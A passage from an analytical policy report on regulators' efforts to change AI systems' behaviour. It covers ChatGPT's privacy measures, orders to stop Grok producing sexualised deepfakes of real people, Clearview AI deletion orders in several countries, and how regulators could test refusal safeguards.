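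European pressure also better explains the first opt-out switch. In April 2023 the Canadian investigation had only just begun, while the Garante had given OpenAI until the end of the month to let users object to training. OpenAI improved the switch a year later, the same month it attended a Garante hearing. Canadian investigators were also testing ChatGPT then, so timing alone cannot show which regulator had more influence on the improvement, or whether either did.

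Almost all the evidence about the newer measures comes from OpenAI. The regulators published slightly different versions of a joint summary. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada states as fact that OpenAI has retired its earlier models and trained the current ones with the new safeguards. In Alberta's version, OpenAI "has indicated" that it did so, which better reflects what the regulators knew.

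Even without access to OpenAI's systems, the regulators could have asked a current model the questions they had asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The answers would have shown whether ChatGPT now reveals less about private individuals, but not whether the filter was responsible, because OpenAI had also changed web search and other safeguards. To isolate the filter's effect, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the filter and one without, and let the regulators compare their answers.

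## Stopping a model from producing sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, people began using Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, on a large scale to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised deepfakes. Brazil ordered the social network X to make Grok refuse such requests, and Canada's federal commissioner asked for its image tool to be suspended. After X announced a fix, Brazilian authorities also tested what Grok produced, which no regulator had done in the ChatGPT or Replika cases.

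### How many images Grok made

The Canadian findings, published as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), describe three ways to use Grok:

- **The @Grok account on X** replies in public threads, so anyone who can see the thread can see the image.
- **Grok on X** is a chat function inside the social network. Its images stay private unless the user shares a link.
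- **Standalone Grok** is a separate app and website, also private by default.

X Corp. provides Grok on X, and xAI operates the other two. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. Both companies said they learned on 28 December that users were making sexualised images without consent.

Estimates of the scale differ because researchers measured different things:

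| Who made the estimate | Method | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group | Extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children |
| *The New York Times* | Analysed the 4.4 million images Grok had posted | Nine days to 8 January | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
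| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | Reviewed the @Grok account's posts for 24 hours | 5 to 6 January | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| AI Forensics, a non-profit group | Analysed more than 20,000 images | 25 December to 1 January | More than half contained people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |

Brazil's regulator cited a press estimate of one sexualised image a minute, less than a hundredth of Oh's rate. None of these figures measures how many images were made without consent, because an image does not show whether the person agreed.

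The companies had no better figures. By 6 March, X Corp. had removed 126 posts containing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after users in Canada reported them. xAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it could not reliably produce a breakdown for standalone Grok. The commissioner took no position on the total.

### X's restrictions in January 2026

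X and xAI introduced restrictions in stages. The table follows the companies' own accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Who and where | Product | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | No image generation without a paid X subscription | Non-subscribers worldwide | @Grok account | 1 |
| 8 January | Refusal to make sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people | All users | @Grok account | 3 |
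| 14 January | The same refusal | All users, including subscribers | Grok on X and standalone Grok | 3 |
| 14 January | No images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | Users in countries where such images are illegal | @Grok account and Grok on X | 3 |
| 20 January | Block on non-consensual images of real people | All users worldwide | Grok and the @Grok account on X | 3 |

The dates are hard to reconcile. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that all three products had refused these requests since 14 January. But Dias (2026) reports in *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* that X's Brazilian subsidiary told the authorities there that a global block came only on 20 January. The later block may have fixed gaps in the earlier one.

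AI Forensics found that the share of sampled images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen to nearly 10% by 13 and 14 January. This is good evidence that something changed on X after 8 January. However, the share depends on what people request as well as what Grok refuses, and the new subscription rule had changed who could make requests. X Corp. reported a more modest improvement to Canada, saying that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half, but it did not give the starting number.

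Tests using fixed requests come closer to measuring a behaviour change. Reuters reporters submitted photographs of themselves to Grok in two rounds, on 14–16 January and 27–28 January. According to Dias, Grok produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts. The second round began a week after the date X gave for its global block.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day. Both acted through their communications authorities, not under privacy law. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X introduced safeguards, and Indonesia restored it conditionally on 1 February. Like the ChatGPT block in Italy, these blocks were level 1 changes, and users elsewhere could still edit photographs of Indonesians and Malaysians.

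### Brazil's tests and orders

The ANPD began testing Grok on 9 January, five days before it received a complaint from Erika Hilton, a member of Brazil's Congress. Its staff tested free versions at two web addresses until 16 January, using only photographs of an ANPD employee. They used no images of children, real or synthetic.

ANPD (2026), a technical note, reports that when staff asked for explicit images without supplying a photograph, Grok blurred the images and refused to remove the blurring. When staff supplied photographs of an employee, Grok changed the employee's clothes and placed the employee in a sexualised setting. The safeguard was therefore weaker for photo editing, the function that had caused the scandal.

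The tests showed that Grok could still produce such images, but not how often. The note does not give the number of attempts or the date of each result, so the successful edits may have come before the restrictions of 14 January. It also does not identify which of the two sites produced them. One was xAI's own site, grok.com. The other, grokimagine.ai, is not among the routes to Grok listed in the Canadian findings. If it belonged to another company, X could argue that a failure there proved little about its own safeguards.

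The note also explains why Brazilian privacy law applies. A synthetic image of an identifiable person is personal data, and generating it counts as processing. People who post holiday photographs have not made them available for creating sexual images, and X's rules had led them to expect its tools would not be used that way. The ANPD accepted that users choose to make the images, but held that the harm depends on a function X deliberately built into its platform.

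On 20 January the ANPD joined the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office (MPF) and the National Consumer Secretariat (Senacon) in a recommendation to X's Brazilian subsidiary. MPF, Senacon and ANPD asked it to:

1. Immediately stop Grok from generating sexualised images, video or audio of children, or of identifiable adults without their permission, from real photographs or recordings.
2. Set up procedures within 30 days to find and delete such material already on X.
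3. Suspend the accounts responsible and report on this every month.
4. Give people an effective way to complain.
5. Assess the risks of making synthetic content from people's photographs and recordings.

The first measure had to cover every plan, version and mode of Grok. X had until 27 January to confirm that it had complied and to provide a timetable for the other measures. Idec, a Brazilian consumer organisation, compared the recommendation to "sending a polite letter to a forest fire" and wanted a suspension instead.

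X's Brazilian subsidiary replied on the day of the deadline that it "does not possess technical or legal means to intervene" in how the platform works. It said xAI ran the @Grok account. It described the global block of 20 January and reported removing 5,300 posts and suspending 730 accounts. It also said safeguards had to distinguish between different levels of clothing.

On 11 February the authorities announced that X had supplied no evidence that its measures worked, and that their preliminary tests indicated Grok was still producing sexualised content involving children and non-consenting adults. The ANPD and Senacon ordered X to prevent this immediately and to send detailed proof within five business days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026). The MPF required monthly reports.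 The authorities threatened fines and court action if X did not comply.

The order came 22 days after the recommendation. The February tests are the most important evidence behind the order because they were done after the claimed global block, but neither Digital Policy Alert nor Dias gives the number of attempts or the failure rate.

X sent evidence, but Figueiredo (2026) described it as "largely self-declaratory" in *Brazil’s probe into Grok AI deepfakes to reach preliminary decision by June*. In April the ANPD expected to reach a preliminary decision by the end of June. By early December, no such decision was publicly known, nor was any fine for disobeying the order.

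In June, *Investigação mostra que IA de Elon Musk continua a gerar nudes falsos* (Salvatico, 2026) reported that an investigation had found Grok still making and hosting pornographic deepfakes of celebrities and female politicians. In an August filing with Brazil's electoral authorities, X (2026) still described Grok's developer as a separate company. By late November the ANPD, the Justice Ministry and the Federal Police were checking AI platforms' safeguards against sexual images of children, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026).

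### Canada's finding on consent

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened an investigation of X Corp. and xAI on 15 January and published its findings 147 days later, on 11 June. The ChatGPT investigation had taken more than seven times as long. The Grok investigation had a narrower subject and involved only one regulator, which relied on the companies' written answers and public sources. The Office reported no tests of its own on Grok's images.

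The commissioner argues that a deepfake of an identifiable person counts as that person's information, just as a false statement about them does. In the commissioner's view, a company needs people's express consent to use their photographs in sexualised deepfakes, because sexual information is sensitive, people do not expect this use, and the harm can be serious. The commissioner says X Corp. and xAI had no process for obtaining that consent.

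The companies replied that users bear "primary responsibility" for what they generate. They argued that the user who enters the request is the one collecting and using the photograph, and does so for personal or artistic purposes that PIPEDA does not cover. OpenAI had made a similar argument about ChatGPT's answers.

This defence has some merit, since the user chooses whom to undress. But the user relies on a commercial service to receive the photograph, process it and return the result, so xAI has a chance to refuse each request. The maker of photo-editing software installed on someone's own computer may not have that chance. The commissioner concluded that the companies were accountable for the images. The Brazilian authorities went further and described X as a co-author.

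xAI has continued to emphasise users' responsibility. In July it sued a Grok user over sexual deepfakes of minors, according to Souza (2026), in *xAI de Musk processa usuário do Grok por criar ‘deepfakes’ sexuais*. Later that month it challenged a US law banning "nudification" apps, as Souza (2026) reports in *A acusação da xAI de Elon Musk contra a lei americana*.

A second finding led more directly to a demand about Grok's behaviour. PIPEDA allows companies to use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The commissioner accepted that a general image tool can meet this test, but not one that makes sexualised images of people without their consent. Checking the consent of everyone in every photograph might be impractical, so the companies had to stop Grok from producing such images.

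xAI already had filters on requests and images, including classifiers that looked for particular words. It also used lists of digital fingerprints to detect known child abuse images. Such lists help against copies, but a newly generated image will usually have no matching fingerprint.

In their risk assessments, the companies had not anticipated what happened. xAI rated the risk of occasional sexualised deepfakes as low and did not assess the @Grok account separately, although that account published its images automatically. X Corp. had assessed an earlier image model but did not update the assessment for its replacement, Grok Imagine, until March 2026. It then cited the December incident as evidence that its response procedure worked. The commissioner disagreed, partly because the companies had taken more than ten days to introduce technical restrictions.

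The commissioner made five recommendations:

| Recommendation | Companies' response |
|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine on all products until they can show that safeguards are sufficient to prevent sexualised deepfakes | Refused |
| Adopt a formal process within six months for anticipating privacy problems with new products | Accepted, though they said they already had one |
| Provide yearly independent audits of all three Grok products, with statistics on how well the safeguards work | Accepted |
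| Show within six months that they regularly look for images that get past the safeguards | Accepted |
| Report within three months on clearer warnings and better risk assessments | Accepted |

The companies argued that new safeguards made a suspension unnecessary. xAI said it had improved its detection of images of minors and of requests to remove or alter clothing. It had also stopped non-paying users from generating images in standalone Grok's Imagine tab and limited what they could generate in its Chat tab. The companies promised quarterly reports with statistics and supporting evidence.

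The companies refused the only recommendation that would have stopped the images at once, which was to take Grok Imagine offline until they could show that it was safe. This would have put the burden of proof on the companies, but it would also have stopped lawful uses, such as drawing a landscape. A narrower recommendation to suspend only the editing of photographs of people might have been harder to refuse.

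The commissioner could not force the companies to accept either version. In *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), the commissioner announced the findings and again called for powers to issue orders and fines. The complaint was declared well-founded but not resolved, a stricter outcome than the federal finding on ChatGPT. The first six-month deadlines fall around 11 December 2026.

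### Ireland, the UK and the Clothoff app

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for X in the EU. The DPC contacted X after the first press reports, notified it of a formal inquiry on 16 February and announced the inquiry the next day. It is examining X's compliance with the GDPR's basic principles (Article 5) and its rules on legal basis (Article 6), data protection by design (Article 25) and the assessment of high-risk processing (Article 35) (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

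Article 25 is the most direct route to changing Grok's behaviour, because the DPC could order X to build in refusals. The inquiry concerns Grok's functions within X, so an order might leave standalone Grok unchanged. The DPC had already obtained an undertaking from X in 2024 about training Grok on Europeans' posts. There was no known decision in the image inquiry by early December 2026.

On 3 February the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, opened investigations into X's Irish company and xAI. It is asking whether they processed personal data lawfully and built adequate safeguards into Grok. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had begun investigating X under online safety law on 12 January.

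On 1 October 2025, Italy's Garante ordered the company behind Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude images from photographs, to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The company is based in the British Virgin Islands. The Garante objected that anyone, including a child, could use the app to create nude images of real people, and that the app did not check whether those people had agreed.

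The Clothoff order required a level 1 change, but because the app has a single purpose, blocking access also ends the harmful behaviour for the users the block covers. The Garante therefore did not have to decide which requests Clothoff should refuse. As in the DeepSeek case, the order's effect depends on a foreign company's cooperation. For Grok, the Garante issued only a warning, in January, that sexualised images of real people could violate the GDPR.

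### Which pressure led to which restriction

So many authorities acted in January that X's motives are difficult to separate. The order of events still rules out some explanations:

| Change | Press coverage | National blocks | Criminal inquiries | Privacy regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January: subscription rule and refusals by @Grok | Probably the main cause | None yet | Possible minor role | Little role; no formal investigation of the images yet |
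| 14 January: refusals extended to other products | Contributed | Probably contributed | Possible | Probably minor; Canada began its investigation the next day |
| 20 January: claimed global block | Contributed, after journalists found gaps | Probably contributed, as both were still in force | Possible | Possible, through complaints and contact before Brazil's recommendation |
| Reported by June: new filters and limits on free users | Possible | None in Indonesia or Malaysia | Possible | Probably contributed, through Canada's draft findings |
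| June: promises of audits and quarterly reports | Little | None | Little | Main cause |

French prosecutors had been looking into Grok's images since early January, but police did not search X's Paris offices until 3 February. The search therefore cannot explain the January restrictions, although fear of prosecution might. Ofcom opened its investigation two days before the restrictions of 14 January, and that may have mattered more than anything a privacy regulator did that week.

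Brazil's recommendation has the same date as the claimed global block. The recommendation itself probably did not cause the block, because X could hardly have designed and introduced it in a few hours. But Brazilian officials had already been in contact with X, and X sent them a letter on 19 January.

The evidence that a regulator got results is strongest in Canada. The privacy commissioner asked for independent audits, an unusual and specific request, and X and xAI agreed to them while rejecting the commissioner's legal conclusions. The evidence that the commissioner prompted the new filters is weaker because the companies, like OpenAI, had already taken the measures they described in their reply to the draft findings.

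Legal pressure has also continued outside privacy law. On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns both companies, alleging that it broke state consumer protection laws, according to C-Level Folha's *Oregon e Virgínia processam SpaceX por imagens sexualizadas geradas por IA* (2026). The company again blamed users, saying they had violated its terms of service.

### What an order to refuse has to specify

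Brazil ordered that Grok stop making certain images, and X claimed that it had stopped. To settle that kind of dispute, a regulator has to specify which requests the model must refuse and how to test whether it refuses them.

On 8 January X restricted the @Grok account but left standalone Grok for later. Brazil's demand avoided this gap by naming all plans, versions and modes. But its January tests covered only free versions, at a time when X had reserved image generation by @Grok for subscribers. A complete test would need free and paid accounts on all three products.

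X restricted sexualised images of real people for users in countries where the images are illegal. But a man in Portugal can upload a photograph of a woman in Brazil, and Grok usually cannot determine where she lives. Brazil's recommendation aimed to protect Brazilian citizens but did not specify which users' requests Grok had to refuse. Only a worldwide refusal would reliably protect them, and a regulator could check it by testing Grok from several countries. X might object that this lets one country set the rules for all users, although it said it had already introduced a global block.

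Neither Brazil nor Canada drew an exact line between sexualised and ordinary images. A bikini picture could be an advertisement that the person shown agreed to or a way to harass a classmate. Consent is even harder to test because it does not appear in the photograph. A regulator could require Grok to refuse all sexualised edits of real people, which is easy to check but also blocks edits of consenting adults. Or it could allow edits with verified consent, which would require xAI to collect more personal data. In either case, any test of the filter should include harmless requests to show whether it blocks too much.

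Neither Brazil nor Canada set a maximum failure rate. Brazil demanded prevention, and Canada asked for safeguards "sufficient to prevent" the images. Brazil came closest when it asked X to state the acceptable and remaining risks in its assessment, but this left the company to propose its own standard.

A numerical limit on how often Grok fails to refuse matters because no number of refusals can prove that it always refuses, and a single image would disprove it. Suppose a regulator makes 300 independent attempts of one kind and Grok refuses them all. A model that failed 1% of the time would pass this test only about 5% of the time, so the regulator could be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts, all refused. Even a 1% failure rate could be too high for a popular service, because 100,000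 such requests a day would produce 1,000 images.

A regulator could set a failure rate above which it would suspend the tool, while keeping every such image unlawful so that the threshold doesn't permit some abuse. Without any threshold, a company can keep promising to improve, as xAI did when it told Canada that it aimed to improve prevention "continually over time".

The results also depend on who chooses the requests. If xAI knew them in advance, it could train Grok to refuse those and little else. A regulator would do better to keep part of the test secret, change the test as users change their methods, and repeat it after each major update. It should also run the same requests before and after a promised fix, and publish the number of attempts and failures but not the requests.

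Safeguards against sexualised images of children are the hardest to test, because generating such images can be a crime. The ANPD understandably did not use children's photographs in its January tests, but those tests therefore could not measure the most serious harm. Investigators can instead check whether Grok recognises that harmless photographs of children show minors, and examine the company's records of blocked requests. Direct tests would require legal authorisation and strict controls over any images they produced.

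## Deleting people from a facial recognition database

xAI has to catch each forbidden request to Grok as it arrives. A facial recognition service looks like an easier target for regulators, because it can only find people whose faces it has stored. If the company deletes someone's records, that person disappears from the results. Regulators on three continents have told Clearview AI, which sells such a service to police and other government agencies, to delete faces. Clearview has fought some of these demands in court and ignored others.

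### How Clearview finds a face

The fullest public description comes from a UK tribunal that heard evidence from Clearview's general counsel in November 2022. The Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) reproduces its findings:

1. Automated programs called scrapers copy photographs from public web pages. They also copy the page address, nearby text and, on social media, the profile's name and description.
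2. Clearview discards pictures that contain no face.
3. A recognition model converts each face into a template (the tribunal calls it a set of vectors), which is a long list of numbers. Similar faces produce similar numbers.
4. Clearview stores the templates in one database, the page details in another and the photographs with a cloud provider.
5. A police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person. The model makes a template of that face too, and the software looks for stored templates close to it.
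6. The officer gets up to 120 matching photographs, with links to the pages they came from. A green or amber circle shows how close each match is, but the officer decides whether it is the same person.

The database held over 20 billion images in October 2022. At the estimated growth rate of 75 million images a day, it would have doubled in about nine months.

The model and the database are separate. The model has learned to measure faces in general, and it can make a template of someone who has never appeared in the database. The regulators' orders concern the database. British Columbia's order, for example, covers images and "biometric facial arrays", its term for templates. Clearview could obey it in full and still have a working recognition model. (Orders to destroy a model are a different remedy, which the next section covers.)

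Deleting faces is a level 5 change, and it alters the result of the next search.

### Orders in seven countries

Because Clearview has no office in the European Union, it has no lead authority there, which left each national regulator to act for its own residents.

| Place | Date | Demand | Fine | Paid? | Data deleted? | Local sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (federal) | 3 February 2021 | Recommendation to leave the market, stop collecting and delete | None; no power to fine | Not applicable | Clearview refused | Stopped in July 2020 |
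| British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec | 14 December 2021 | Binding orders to the same effect | None | Not applicable | Unconfirmed; Clearview went to court | Stopped in July 2020 |
| Australia | 14 October 2021 | Stop collecting, and destroy images and templates within 90 days | None | Not applicable | Unconfirmed | Police trials ended in March 2020 |
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | Stop collecting, delete, and appoint an EU representative | €20 million | Not enforced by October 2025 | Unconfirmed | None, according to Clearview |
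| UK | 18 May 2022 | Stop collecting and delete | £7,552,800 | Under appeal | Not required during the appeal | Trials ended in March 2020 |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | Stop collecting and delete | €20 million | Not enforced by October 2025 | Unconfirmed | None, according to Clearview |
| France | 17 October 2022 | Stop collecting and delete within two months | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 | Not enforced by October 2025 | Unconfirmed | None, according to Clearview |
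| Netherlands | Announced 3 September 2024 | Stop the violations, or pay up to €5.1 million more | €30.5 million | Not enforced by October 2025 | Unconfirmed | None, according to Clearview |

The entries on EU enforcement are based on information from noyb, the Austrian privacy group behind two of the ChatGPT complaints. In October 2025, noyb said that EU regulators had found no way to enforce their fines and bans against Clearview. The EU fines and the French penalty totalled €95.7 million.

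Escalation achieved little in France. The French regulator, the CNIL, first gave Clearview two months to stop collecting faces and delete those it had. When the company did not respond, the CNIL imposed the fine and threatened a further €100,000 for each day of delay. It then added the €5.2 million because Clearview had sent no proof of compliance. In the Netherlands, Clearview did not object to the decision and so lost its right to appeal, which matters little to a company if nobody can collect the fine.

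Clearview appealed against the Australian regulator's decision but withdrew in August 2023, so the order stood. A year later, Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, decided not to spend more on the case, pointing to investigations in other countries and a class action in the United States. She did not say that Clearview had complied. Her office could have asked a federal court to enforce the order, but even if it had won, Clearview had no Australian business to lose. The decision is understandable for one regulator with a limited budget, but if every regulator reasoned this way, a company could escape enforcement by breaking the law in enough countries.

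### Whether UK law applies at all

In the UK, Clearview has delayed the deletion order by appealing on the grounds that the regulator lacks jurisdiction. UK law suspends both the order and the fine until the appeal ends.

UK data protection law can apply to a company abroad if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Clearview's UK clients made 721 searches during a trial between June 2019 and March 2020, but by the time the ICO acted, all of the company's customers were foreign.

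On 17 October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled for Clearview. It accepted that the company's customers monitor behaviour, because matching photographs can reveal where someone has been, whom they know and what work they do. It also accepted that Clearview's processing relates to this monitoring. But DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) explains that the tribunal placed Clearview's work outside the scope of the law because the company served only foreign law enforcement and security agencies and their contractors.

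The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling on 6 October 2025. It held that the exclusion covers activities that EU member states have reserved for themselves, not a private company's services to foreign governments. It also interpreted monitoring more broadly than the lower tribunal had, to include automatically collecting and sorting data that someone else may later use to profile people, even if no human is watching. The regulator won on three of its four grounds, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

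Clearview obtained permission on 19 December to take the case to the Court of Appeal, which listed it for 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three disputed questions as the campaign group Privacy International described them to the court:

- Does Clearview itself monitor behaviour?
- If not, does its processing relate to monitoring by its customers?
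- If so, does the work escape UK law because those customers are foreign states?

Clearview's position would have the strange effect of letting the company keep collecting images of British faces for other customers as long as it gave up its UK ones. A broad reading of the law, on the other hand, would let the UK regulate an American company's work for foreign police, such as Panama's, who have no say in UK law. The Upper Tribunal did not think this violated the respect that states owe one another.

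A win for the ICO would settle only whether it had jurisdiction. More than four years after the ICO issued the fine and the deletion order, the First-tier Tribunal would then have to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine and the order were justified.

### The Canadian rulings

Clearview made a similar argument in British Columbia and lost. In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, the Court of Appeal for British Columbia upheld the provincial order on 18 February 2026. Clearview had argued that it no longer did business in the province and that its scrapers collected images regardless of where people were. The court thought the second point strengthened the regulator's case. Clearview's business depends on collecting faces from everywhere, and the company said it could not exclude British Columbia, so its connection with the province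 was substantial.

The court also rejected the defence that the photographs were public. British Columbia lets companies use personal information from publications such as magazines, books and newspapers without consent. The regulator had reasonably decided that social media was different, because users write most of it and keep some control over what they post. Clearview's own purpose was commercial, not law enforcement, even though it sold searches to the police.

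In 2025, Alberta's Court of King's Bench held that Alberta's law applied to Clearview. Justice Feasby observed that the rule of law "would not mean much" if a company could escape an investigation by leaving. But he also found that the law's narrow definition of publicly available information violated freedom of expression, because it could also restrict ordinary search engines. He still upheld the order because the regulator had separately found Clearview's purpose unreasonable.

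When the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface* reviewed the cases, the Quebec court had ruled only on confidentiality, not on the order itself. In the British Columbia case, Clearview applied to the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal on 20 April 2026, and the two sides had exchanged written arguments by early June, according to the docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026).

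### Can Clearview tell who lives where?

Clearview can follow an order to delete photos of one country's residents only if it can identify those residents, which it says it can't do. A photograph does not show where the person lives. In January 2022, after checking 3 billion images, the company estimated that 2% of its images carried data on where they were taken. Its chief executive had earlier guessed 10%. Social networks usually remove this data when someone uploads a picture.

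Yet Clearview has tried to exclude one place. The UK tribunal found that, after a settlement in Illinois in May 2022, the company had:

- blocked searches of photographs whose location data placed them in Illinois;
- stopped making templates from new photographs with such data;
- stopped making templates from images on servers with Illinois internet addresses;
- stopped making templates from images on websites with words such as "Chicago" or "Illinois" in their addresses.

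Clearview had agreed to measures of this kind during earlier litigation in Illinois. British Columbia's commissioner knew about them before issuing the December 2021 order and asked whether Clearview could do the same in the province. Clearview said it could not but did not explain why.

There is no obvious technical reason for the difference, since a filter that can search for "Chicago" can also search for "Vancouver". Even 2% of 20 billion images is 400 million photographs with a known location.

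Clearview is right, however, that such filters would miss most people. A woman in Vancouver might have four photographs online: one with location data, one on a Vancouver clinic's website, one on a friend's Instagram page and one from a holiday in Lisbon. Illinois-style filters would probably catch the first two and miss the others. They would also remove a selfie that a tourist from Lisbon took in Vancouver. Clearview complained that the order is ambiguous about such visitors, since it refers to "individuals" in British Columbia and not to residents.

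Clearview could find more of the woman's photographs by running its own search on the first two. That would be effective, but the company would have to sort people by where they live, which would be a new intrusion, and it might delete photographs of someone who only looks like her.

British Columbia's regulator ordered Clearview to make "best efforts" to stop collecting faces from the province and to delete those already collected, but left the method open. Clearview called the order too vague to enforce. The court considered it reasonable because the company had not explained what it could and could not do, and the wording obliged it to work that out with the commissioner. However, this flexibility means nobody can yet say what compliance would look like. The commissioner could set the Illinois measures as a minimum, then search Clearview's database for a few hundred volunteers from the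 province before and after the deletion and publish how many could still be found.

The disagreement is about who should bear the uncertainty over which faces belong to a country's residents. A deletion order removes a small fraction of those residents if Clearview may keep every face it cannot link to a country, but one country's order could empty the database if Clearview must delete every face that might belong to a resident. This may be why Clearview argued in the Court of Appeal that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

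### Why an opt-out needs a template

Deleting a person's data once is not enough, because the scrapers keep running. Suppose a woman in Melbourne asks Clearview to remove her, and it deletes all her photographs and templates. A week later a friend posts a wedding picture that includes her, and a scraper copies it. Clearview can recognise her as someone who asked to be removed only if it has kept a template of her face to compare with the new picture. For the opt-out to last, she therefore has to send a photograph of her face to a company she distrusts, and the company has to keep a template of it indefinitely.

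OpenAI's blocklist has a similar drawback, but a face is more sensitive than a name, because people can't change it.

Regulators have mostly said that the law requires consent before collection, so an opt-out cannot make the database lawful. People also cannot opt out of a database they have never heard of. Clearview used to offer UK residents a removal procedure, but the tribunal noted that it relied on them to start the process.

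Australia's regulator ordered Clearview to destroy data that included the templates from opt-out requests. The same order required Clearview to stop collecting Australian faces, and if it does, it no longer needs the templates to block them. But if the company cannot tell which faces are Australian and keeps scraping, destroying the templates removes the only protection that people who opted out had.

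In January 2021, the Hamburg regulator took a narrower approach and told Clearview to delete the template of one complainant, Matthias Marx, but not his photographs. Clearview could have complied and then made a new template from the next picture of him it found.

A regulator could allow Clearview to keep the face template of someone who asks to be excluded, solely for the purpose of excluding them, and forbid customers to search it. That would help individuals who know about Clearview, but it would not fulfil an order covering a whole population.

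### What the Illinois settlement achieved

The remedy that did bind Clearview came from a lawsuit and not from a privacy regulator. In May 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, and several community groups sued the company under Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* of 2008. This law requires companies to obtain written consent before they collect face templates, and lets people sue without waiting for a regulator. Under the settlement of May 2022, Clearview agreed to:

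- stop giving most private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States access to its database, permanently;
- give no access to Illinois police and other state and local agencies for five years;
- keep trying to filter out photographs from Illinois for five years;
- offer Illinois residents an opt-out form and pay $50,000 to advertise it;
- stop giving police officers free trials without their employers' approval.

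The settlement applied nationally, but its effects were limited. Clearview had told a court in 2020 that it was already closing its private customers' accounts, so the ban mainly prevented it from reversing that decision. It could still sell searches to federal agencies and to police in the other 49 states. It did not have to delete Americans' faces from its database, and the restrictions specific to Illinois expire in 2027. Clearview also announced that it would offer private companies its recognition model without the database.

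The evidence that Clearview kept its promises is limited too. The UK tribunal's account of the Illinois filters is based on testimony from the company's own lawyer and gives no figure for how many Illinois residents the filters missed.

The Illinois settlement is hard to compare directly with the European orders because it left Clearview its main customers, while the orders threatened the database itself. Companies more readily obey demands that do less harm to their business, which probably explains part of the difference in compliance. But Clearview also refused Canada's deletion request, which carried no fine, and gave the French regulator no evidence that it had done anything.

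### Assets, customers and managers within reach

Clearview is a Delaware company with its headquarters in New York. If it broke the settlement, the ACLU could go back to an Illinois court, whose orders other American courts would enforce. But American courts generally do not collect other countries' fines, so France or Greece could seize only what Clearview owned in Europe, where it says it has no place of business.

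Illinois law also set damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or deliberate one. For a million people, even the lower figure would come to $1 billion. The ACLU wanted restrictions, not damages, but other people's claims for damages gave Clearview a strong reason to limit its liability.

Even when a company has assets within legal reach, the people affected may not get a remedy. Clearview could not afford to compensate the people in a separate federal class action, so their lawyers accepted a 23% stake in the company. A federal appeals court has since thrown out that deal, partly because no representative of the nationwide class had agreed to its "meager" benefits, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. The judges thought the deal served largely to preserve the lawyers' chance of a large payment, according to Bilyk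 (2026), *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say*.

A regulator that cannot force Clearview to comply can still act against its customers. Sweden's regulator fined the national police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using the service unlawfully. The Dutch regulator warned that Dutch organisations using Clearview could expect heavy fines. Canada's federal police used the service until Clearview withdrew in 2020, during the joint investigation. British Columbia's appeal court thought the timing suggested that Clearview withdrew because of the investigation.

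The link to regulators' actions is weaker in the UK and Australia, where trials ended in March 2020, before the two countries' regulators opened their joint investigation in July. Press reports about Clearview that January may have had more influence.

Pressure on customers produces a level 1 change. It stops local police from searching the database, but foreign police can still find the country's residents in it. Google, Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and LinkedIn told Clearview to stop scraping photographs from their sites, but the Canadian regulators found that it continued.

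On 28 October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties to its fines, and Austria has done so. Austria's regulator had found in 2023 that Clearview broke the law, but had not fined it. In 2024 the Dutch regulator began to examine whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable if they knew about the violations and failed to stop them.

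Holding managers personally liable avoids the problem of collecting a fine from a company with no European assets, because managers may want to travel to Europe, where a conviction could expose them to arrest. But prosecutors would have to prove individual guilt, which is harder than showing that a company broke the GDPR, and a manager who stays in the United States could probably avoid punishment.

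## Halting training and removing data from a trained model

Unlike Clearview's recognition software, a language model has no separate database of people to delete, because it stores what it learned about them in its weights. Privacy regulators can stop a company from training on personal data or try to have the data removed afterwards. They have stopped training within days, but removal depends on an unsettled legal question and on techniques that often hide information without erasing it.

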